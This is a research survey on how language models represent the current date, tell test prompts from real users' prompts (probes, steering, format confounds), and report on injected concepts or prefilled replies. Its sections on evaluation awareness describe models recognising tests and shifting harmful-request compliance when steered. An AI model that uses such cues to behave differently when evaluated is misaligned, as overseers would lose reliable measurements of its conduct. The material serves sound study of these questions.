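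The experiment explains how date confusion passes from one Gemini model to the next, but not how the first model acquired it. Reinforcement learning could have played a part in the first model, although Gemini 3 Flash showed the behaviour without it. Google DeepMind's companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, found that versions of Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro with only pre-training and SFT behaved much like the released versions on a range of safety tests.

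Models outside the Gemini family also doubt the date. A reader of Google DeepMind's post on filtering ran a quick test and found that two of Google's open Gemma models disbelieved dates, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B did. The newest Gemini model the team tested is 3.1 Pro. Google has since released newer ones, and there seems to be no public measurement of whether they still doubt the date.

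### The current year implied by verb tense

All of this evidence concerns what models write about the date. A model's choice of verbs can also reveal what year it takes to be the present, even if it doesn't mention the year. A writer today would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2060 there" with "will".

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, turned this into a test. For each year y, they gave a model the prompt "In y there" and added up the probabilities of "was" and "were", then those of "is", "are" and "will". The year that the model associates with the present is the first one for which

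P(past tense | "In y there") < P(present or future tense | "In y there")

They call this the associative current year. The five verbs together received over 90% of the probability on average, so the test covers most of what the models predict. Across 13 base models, the result missed the true training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which looks for the month whose texts have the lowest perplexity for the model, missed by an average of 2.71 years. The table shows four of the models.

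| Model | Training cutoff | Verb tense | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | 2022 | Early 2020 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, which did not switch tense until January 2029. Without that model, the average would be under five months.

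The result also held when the verb came before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019". For these sentences, the researchers compared the probability of the whole sentence in the past and present tenses. The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply. The model therefore assigns a low probability to later dates in either tense.

Naming an event instead of a year didn't work. Given "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense, although the Games were still more than two years away when the models' training data ended. The expectation seems to depend on the digits of the year, not on a general timeline of events.

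### A match with counts, and a single direction

OLMo 2's pre-training data are public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where this expectation comes from. The pre-training had two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected material. In a sample of the data from each stage, they counted how often each verb followed the exact phrase "In [year] there" and how often it appeared anywhere in a sentence with the year. Then they applied the same definition to the counts.

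In the first stage, counting the exact phrase gave 2020 and the looser count gave 2017, while the two OLMo 2 models gave 2021 and 2022. After the second stage, the counts gave 2024 and 2023, and the models gave 2023 and 2024. The year the models treated as the present changed with the training text. But a table of word counts gives nearly the same answer, so the verb test alone shows an expectation only in the modest sense.

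The researchers therefore also intervened on the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B. They looked for a single direction, a vector u of length 1, that determines the tense. Take the hidden state h at the last token of the year in "In 1850, there", and the corresponding hidden state h_source in "In 2300, there". The intervention replaces only the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h + (u · h_source − u · h) · u

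If u · h is −4 and u · h_source is 3, replacing the first value with the second adds 7 times u and leaves every other direction as it was for 1850. If u carries the relevant information, the model should now continue the text as it would for 2300. The researchers found a direction that worked in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs in which both years called for the same tense anyway. The search found no working direction in a network with random weights.

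In the early layers, the direction also responded to numbers that only looked like years. Swapping in the hidden state for 1789 from the sum "999 − 1 + 1789 is" changed the tense as if 1789 were a date. The swap stopped working in the later layers, where the direction seems to apply only to actual dates.

So the model encodes whether a year falls before or after the time it has learned to treat as the present, and uses this to choose a verb. This is more than a table of counts can do, but it doesn't amount to registering that a document is unusual, because "In 2060 there will" is an ordinary way to start a sentence.

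### The current year a model states

In the other half of the study, van Adrichem and colleagues asked the model directly for the current year. They used ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year that begins by naming the year, and averaged the years the model gave. They call this average the declarative current year.

Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B gave no consistent answer. Its answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. After SFT, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts and gave that year an average probability of 60%. The SFT data mentioned 2023 more often than any other year.

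To see what SFT contributed, the researchers repeated it with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on one year, but it was 2021. When they added a constant to all four-digit numbers, the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount. Adding 200, for example, moved it to 2223. Learning to follow instructions evidently makes the model answer consistently, and the years in the SFT data largely determine which year it gives.

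Results differed again when the researchers asked for the latest holders of 18 titles and offices, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave the answer that was correct at the training cutoff 4% of the time and an older answer 81% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half of these questions.

The year a model states also seems to depend on different parts of the network than its verb tense does. Switching off parts of OLMo 2 7B had the largest effect on verb tense at the tokens of the year. For direct questions, the tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording, and the most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even if it had nothing to do with time.

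### Changing one year without the other

Chatbots often get the date from their system prompt. The researchers tested how well this works by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" and then replacing 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the prompt exactly for 94.6% of the 351 years. The year implied by its verb tense matched for only six (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A model told that it is 2150 will answer "2150" when asked for the year, but still use the future tense for events in 2100.

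These figures are for one small model. The table shows how often the two years matched the system prompt in some others.

| Model | Stated year | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B adjusted its verbs to the exact year about half the time, so the separation isn't absolute. Larger models might overcome it, but these results show no steady trend with size. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B reached 36.2%, well above the 9-billion-parameter version. Requiring an exact match is also strict, since a model that shifts its tense a year or two away from the target fails.

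Stronger methods also had difficulty changing both the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply. After supervised fine-tuning on data with shifted years, OLMo 2 1B stated the new year correctly or within a year for all eight targets, but its verb tenses matched only one. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the year implied by the tenses within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Editing the weights for the stated year had the opposite effect.

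A person can make a similar mistake in January, writing the previous year on a form but giving the right year when asked. The habit and the answer come from different sources, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. In OLMo 2, the habit comes from pre-training and the answer mostly from SFT or the prompt. Asking such a model what year it is therefore reveals little about the expectation that affects its verb tenses, and a correct answer doesn't show that this expectation has changed.

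Gemini's date confusion differs from the split in OLMo 2, whose explicit answer followed the prompt more than its verbs did. Gemini treated a correctly stated date as part of a test in its explicit reasoning. Google DeepMind's results suggest that Gemini learned this response from the example replies in SFT, so different replies might have taught it to treat a later date as a sign that its own knowledge was old.

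## Probes that tell test prompts from real users' prompts

Gemini's suspicion that real news was part of a test is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model with this ability may behave differently when tested. The ability also bears on whether models have expectations about their inputs, because a model that can tell a tester's prompt from a user's has some information about where its inputs come from, which might help it recognise an unusual one.

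### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer job.

Open models do less well. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them on 500 of the chat transcripts. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07.

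The method has since improved. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used 746 newer transcripts and a pool of 20 questions, such as whether the output was for an end user or for someone scoring it. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could fail for another. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

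Some of this success depends on clues unrelated to testing. When six models judged real conversations that each of the six had taken part in, the identity of the model in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The wording of the question also mattered. On a set of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked why the request was made, but nearly always did when asked where it came from.

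Li and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound on what a model would recognise without being asked. The models were also judging finished transcripts, so their answers don't show whether they detect the difference while responding to a prompt. Researchers investigate that by training probes on hidden states.

### Training a probe on the two classes

A simple probe needs only a few pairs of prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs in which one prompt has a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other has "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

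v = (1/16) · Σ (h_user,i − h_evaluator,i)

The score of a new prompt is how far its hidden state extends in this direction:

score = (v · h) / ‖v‖

A high score means the prompt resembles the "real user" prompts, and a low score means it resembles the "evaluator" prompts. The researchers computed a separate v for each layer of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested the probes on real users' prompts from WildChat and questions from MASK, a test of honesty. In each model, the probe for the best layer separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7, although the probes for some layers did worse than chance.

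Olmo 3 is available at several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could check when this signal appears. The base versions already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearly stronger, and later training changed it little. The direction v also barely changed after fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the fine-tuned version and later ones, where 1 means the same direction. The base version's direction was less similar to the later ones, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one.

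It makes sense that a base model separates these prompts, because web text contains both exam questions and informal requests, and different text follows each. Telling them apart therefore helps the model predict the next token. The model could do this by distinguishing two kinds of writing, without representing who sent the prompt or why.

### Rewriting users' messages as exam questions

Test prompts and users' prompts usually differ in format. Benchmark questions often have lettered options, for example, which are rare in users' messages. A probe trained to separate the two could therefore score almost perfectly by responding only to format.

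Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by varying format and context independently. "Context" here means whether a prompt comes from a test or from someone seeking help. The design has four groups of prompts, and one can reproduce it as follows:

1. Take questions from standard benchmarks. Devbunova used MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and school mathematics.
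2. Take the first messages of real conversations, in this case from the ShareGPT collection. Sort the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and draw the same number of user messages in each length range. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.
3. Have a language model sort the user messages by which benchmark format would suit them, and discard those that suit none. Then have it rewrite the rest in that format. For multiple choice, the instructions required exactly four options, the original intent and information, no indication of the right answer and no mention of a test.
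4. Remove any answers that the rewriting model has added, such as a completed "Answer:" field.
5. Take test material in a conversational format. Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
6. Run all four groups through the model being studied and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at several layers.

The probe is a logistic regression, which learns a vector w and a constant b and estimates

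P(test | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Devbunova trained two probes for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from the benchmark questions and the original user messages, so format alone was enough to get every label right. The paired probe learned from 80% of the prompts in all four groups, with the rest held out for testing. Each format now appeared under both labels, so format alone was no longer enough. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

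| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from the dialogue test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was evidently detecting format. Putting a user's message into a benchmark layout was enough to make the probe classify it as a test, and the probe classified test items without that layout as users' messages. The results were similar at the other layers. Tone made almost no difference. When Devbunova rewrote users' messages in formal academic prose but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as tests. The effect of format was stronger after leaked answers were removed. Before that, the probe had classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

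Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as evidence that it learned the context, but it may have learned to recognise the collections the prompts came from instead. All the conversational test items came from MuTual, whose opening lines are shorter than the other prompts and were written as part of a dialogue between two people. All the user messages came from ShareGPT, and a single language model had rewritten them into benchmark format. The held-out prompts came from the same collections, so a probe that recognised these traits would also do well on them.

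Another result makes this more likely. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test, although both collections consist of harmful requests written for testing models. Training the paired probe on some collections and testing it on others would be a stronger check. Anyone repeating the experiment should also keep each message and its rewrite together in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on content it was trained on.

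Open models did poorly when Nayan and colleagues asked them directly to classify the same prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on the chat transcripts to 0.491 on these prompts, slightly below chance, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both labelled benchmark-style prompts as tests whether or not the content came from a user, so their answers depended on the prompt's style, like the standard probe's.

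### Word counts and the wording of the contrast

Researchers can avoid this problem when building a probe by using pairs of prompts that differ only in a phrase about users or evaluators. But they still have to test the probe on real collections of test prompts and users' prompts, which can differ in format and vocabulary.

Many studies use the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as real requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier to separate them using only how often each word appeared, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to tests, while "write" and "message" were among those that pointed to real requests. Any direction related to multiple-choice questions could therefore score highly on this set, so a high score is weak evidence that a model represents being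 tested.

Noël also tested how well meaningless directions would score, using the prompt pairs from which Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, had built probes for 11 models. For four of the models, Noël chose at random which prompt in each pair to treat as the "test" one, so that the average difference no longer meant anything. The resulting directions still achieved 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, Manek had reported an AUROC of 0.690, while the meaningless directions averaged the equivalent of 0.720 or 0.703, depending on the prompt layout. They scored this well partly because the method reports the best layer and treats an AUROC below 0.5 as equivalent to one the same distance above it, so there are many ways to get a high score by chance.

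The phrases used to build the probe matter too. Noël combined six ways of saying that a prompt was a test with six ways of saying that it was ordinary use, and applied all 36 combinations to the same tasks. Two directions built from the same phrases but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different phrases, the similarity averaged 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was +0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another that differed only in the phrase for ordinary use. Depending on that phrase, a researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware of tests or less aware of them.

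These results concern one way of measuring evaluation awareness and, as Noël points out, do not show that models lack it. But they make differences between models hard to interpret when a study uses only one pair of phrases.

### Whether models use the distinction

Nayan and colleagues built probes from paired prompts to look for the signal in 35 open models, and tested the probes on the 400 prompts that Noël examined. The median depth of the best layer was 46% of the way through the network, and the highest AUROC was 0.86, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The depth is uncertain. For the models in Manek's study, Noël found that just resampling the test prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, because several layers did almost equally well.

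In nearly every model, the probe separated the prompts better than the model's own answers separated the chat transcripts. The researchers also report that probes kept working after changes to the prompts that disrupted the models' answers. In Gemma 2 9B, the accuracy of the answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the changes in this comparison added the same text to every prompt, such as a statement that the assistant was being tested. The words that distinguish the two groups were still there, so the probe may still have relied on them.

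Nayan and colleagues steered models along the probe's direction to find out whether the distinction affects behaviour. Steering at a single layer hardly affected three models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use, changing their AUROC by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once reduced its AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, whereas steering along a random direction changed it by only 0.009. The three-layer steering also raised or lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points.

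Oddly, pushing the hidden states towards "test" made the model comply more often. In a separate experiment with 35 models, stating in the prompt that a grader would assess the response reduced average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and stating that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If the steering had made Llama believe it was being tested, one might expect compliance to fall, as it did when models were told about a grader. It is therefore doubtful that the steering affected behaviour by changing the model's belief about the source of the prompt.

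Heidari and colleagues obtained clear effects from steering one layer at a time. They had another model rate each response from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). Steering towards "evaluator" raised the average by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The two studies measured different behaviour in different models, so this doesn't contradict the weak single-layer result. Steering with a direction built from prompts about evaluators might also just make a model write about evaluation. Without steering, the probe's score for how test-like a prompt was barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models random directions predicted this at least as well.

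A direction can also be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it. Suppose that the average hidden states for two kinds of prompt differ by 1 in each of two dimensions. Within each kind, the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance:

(1/100, 1/1) = (0.01, 1)

The probe therefore almost ignores the first dimension, which is too noisy to help classify a prompt. But moving a hidden state from one average to the other requires equal changes in both dimensions, (1, 1). If the later layers respond mainly to the first dimension, steering along the probe's direction will have little effect.

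Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found such a difference for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference of averages than the best probe direction was. They did not test evaluation awareness, but Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found a similar mismatch. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test. Ten probes could not reliably predict when the symbol would appear, but steering along one of their directions at six layers changed how often it appeared.

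A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information, especially if the experiment steered only one layer. If steering does change the model's behaviour, this shows that the behaviour can depend on that direction, but not that it normally does. To test whether it normally does, one could remove the difference between test prompts and users' prompts from the hidden states and check whether the model then treated the two more alike.

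### Looking like a test and being unlike the training data

There is strong evidence that models encode format, but the evidence on genre is more limited. Changing the tone of users' messages had no effect on Devbunova's standard probe, though other probes might respond to it. None of these experiments isolates the source of a prompt. A model can only infer the source from clues in the text, and sometimes there are none. For example, if a teacher pastes an exam question into a chatbot and a researcher sends the same question as part of a benchmark, with the same surrounding context, the model receives identical tokens and computes identical hidden states.

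Even a model that could perfectly tell test prompts from real users' prompts might not recognise unfamiliar input, because prompts that look like tests may be very common in its training data. Some come from the exercises that developers use in post-training.

Training can also teach a model to remark that a prompt looks like a test. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) examined 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in two stages of post-training. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example responses in the supervised fine-tuning data, and 21% of them mentioned the possibility of a test. In the next stage, which trains the model to prefer one response over another, 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones did so. The base model made such remarks in about 1.2% of its written reasoning at the end of pre-training. They became much more common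 with fine-tuning, fell sharply in preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning. When Olmo 3 remarks that a harmful request may be a test, it may be giving a response it practised on similar prompts in training.

Manek came closest to separating familiarity from resemblance to a test. If models had memorised the 400 prompts, these should have had lower perplexity than similar prompts from elsewhere in the same dataset. They had higher perplexity in every model tested, although probes could still separate the test prompts from the real requests. This counts against simple memorisation, but Noël objects that the two sets being compared for perplexity also differed in format, which affects perplexity. The comparison also treated the 400 prompts as a single group, so it doesn't show whether the test prompts were more or less familiar than the real requests.

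Unfamiliar content can make an input look like a test, as when Gemini interpreted news from after its training cutoff as a simulation. But the two properties don't always occur together. A standard multiple-choice question about chemistry looks very much like a test and closely resembles text the model has been trained on. A long, disorganised message from a customer, mixing two languages with part of an error log, looks like real use and may be unlike almost anything in post-training. A detector of tests should therefore flag only the chemistry question, and a detector of unfamiliar input only the customer's message.

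## What models say about surprising inputs and altered replies

The simplest way to find out whether a chatbot recognises an unfamiliar message is to ask it. A correct answer may not reflect the chatbot's own expectations, though, because any reader could tell that the message is odd. The answer counts as a report of those expectations only if it depends on something inside that particular model. Researchers have tested for this dependence by comparing what models say with the probabilities they assign to text, and by changing a model's hidden states and asking whether it noticed.

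### String probability and verbal judgment

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The models had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities of the two sentences and involves no question:

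Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the verbal measure, they asked the model which sentence was better and told it to reply with "1" or "2". Models may favour one position, so they asked again with the sentences swapped and averaged the results:

Δverbal = ½ · [log P("1" | S₁ first) − log P("2" | S₁ first) + log P("2" | S₂ first) − log P("1" | S₂ first)]

They used eight wordings, one of which asked which sentence the model itself, as a language model, was more likely to produce.

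By either measure, most models usually preferred the grammatical sentence. But the two measures often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each measure picks the grammatical sentence 90% of the time. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 then means they agree on 86.5%, only slightly more. Most of the agreement comes from both measures usually being right.

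### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Even a weak link between a model's answers and its probabilities could indicate privileged access. One can test this by checking whether model A's answers predict A's probabilities better than they predict model B's. The test is informative only if B is very similar to A. Otherwise, A's answers may match its own probabilities better simply because both reflect what A learned in training. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts, but Song and colleagues object that this comparison didn't control for how similar the models were.

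They therefore compared every pair of their 21 models. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no extra advantage in predicting the model's own. The strictest comparison used versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the order of their training data, along with OLMo models of another size.

In a second experiment, the models chose between two words to continue a text. Some texts were nonsense sentences with the grammar of news reports, and others were strings of random words, such as one beginning "Onoclea click bachelorhood". Neither kind of text has a right answer that could make all the models agree. The table shows the average correlation between an OLMo model's answers and the probabilities.

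| Material | Another OLMo model's probabilities | Its own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News from after the training cutoff | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar weakness in a study that asked models to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. The labels measured how strongly a model favored a fact from its training when the prompt contradicted it, for example by placing Paris's landmarks in Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted its own labels with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier reached 50% using only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", so the model's accuracy didn't require access to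 its hidden states.

### Asking whether a prompt is unusual

If these results hold for whole prompts, a chatbot asked "Is this prompt unusual for you?" will give a judgment about the text that a similar model could also have given. That judgment can still be useful. A chatbot would probably call the message of 1,700 apples strange, and rightly, despite the message's low perplexity. But the answer wouldn't show what the chatbot had expected.

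One reason for the result is the transformer's design. Later tokens can't read the top layer's predictions, so a model asked about a sentence would have to recalculate the sentence's probability or rely on unfinished predictions.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently, and the models they tested date from 2024. A model might also have access to a rough signal that something is very surprising without being able to compare two sentences that differ by one word. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from outside inference, and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. But knowing what it would write is different from a model knowing how unusual its input is.

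### Inserting a concept into the hidden states

Changing a model's hidden states while leaving the text alone removes the clues that any reader could see. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded the hidden state h after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

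v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, he added a multiple of v to the hidden states while the model processed the question and wrote its reply.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer the insertion from its own text. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and other Claude models succeeded less often. No released model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an insertion. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect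 an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether inserting a concept made the model more inclined to say yes in general, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no. The insertion did not increase the number of yeses.

The results were much less clear when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. This wording is the closest to what a user might ask about an odd prompt. Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of 50 trials with an insertion, but also on 20% of trials without one. Only two of the replies with an insertion suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

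### Success and false alarms in other models

Two later studies repeated the experiment with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500.

| Model | Reported an insertion | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | | About 20% | 0% |
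| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base version | 39.5–41.7% | | 42.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different layers and insertion strengths. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each column and leave out incoherent replies. With a stronger insertion, the chat version of Gemma reported it about 39% of the time.

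The base version of Gemma reported an insertion on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues compared training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out when models learn to tell the difference. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo reported an insertion 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After preference training, it reported an insertion 9.8 points more often when there was one. Preference training on any one of the subjects they tried produced some ability to tell the difference.

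In Gemma, Macar and colleagues traced the reports to a mechanism much like the one behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals. A group of "gate" features promotes the answer "No" by default. An inserted vector activates many other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and let the model say yes. When the researchers returned the gates to their usual activity during an insertion, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also asked "Notice anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. In both Gemma and Qwen3-235B, this produced more false alarms and fewer correct detections than the original prompt.

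### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

When Qwen3-235B detected an insertion but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more than any other word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They suggest that models name the concept correctly mostly because the insertion itself makes them more likely to write its name.

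Their controls also suggest that some reports were false. At one layer where Qwen seemed to detect insertions well, it also said on 29% of trials with an insertion that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16.3% of the time. Qwen reported an injected thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real at such layers. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself.

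Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish a thought injected into their hidden states from other oddities. In some trials, they left the hidden states alone but began the user's message by telling the model that it was obsessed with something, such as sushi. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials, though they rarely gave false alarms on ordinary ones. When the researchers also let the models answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

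Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. This weakens the case for introspection, but such a sensitivity could still support input awareness. This experiment is also the most similar of these to a user sending an odd message.

However, a model told that it is obsessed with sushi might report a thought about sushi because it is following the instruction. Another result from Lederman and Mahowald makes this simpler explanation more plausible. They replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok." with an unexplained word, such as "Bread." Although the new word was visibly odd, neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injected thought unless there really was one. If odd text were enough to trigger a report, one would expect some false alarms.

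### Finding the altered sentence

Asking a model where an insertion took place, rather than whether one did, avoids the problem of models that tend to say yes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state. They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

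| Training stage and layer of the insertion | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in pre-training, the model's hidden states clearly encoded the location, but the model couldn't report it. By the end, the model could often report it without any post-training, although its success depended heavily on the layer.

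Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, so the transformer's design alone is enough to carry a trace of a large disturbance to later tokens. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that a correct answer may require only a readily available signal, and doesn't show that the model can inspect its own computations more generally. An unusual message from a user may leave a much weaker trace than a vector four times the normal length.

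### Replies the model did not write

Developers can write the beginning of a chatbot's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and have the model continue as though it had written the text itself. This is called prefilling. It is a more natural test than inserting a concept, because it puts odd text in the conversation without directly editing the model's hidden states.

Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states of the sentence before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

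This is good evidence that the answer depended on the model's earlier hidden states, because a reader who saw only the text would have called "bread" out of place in both cases. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the vector had not simply replaced it. Other Claude models showed the effect too, but it was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

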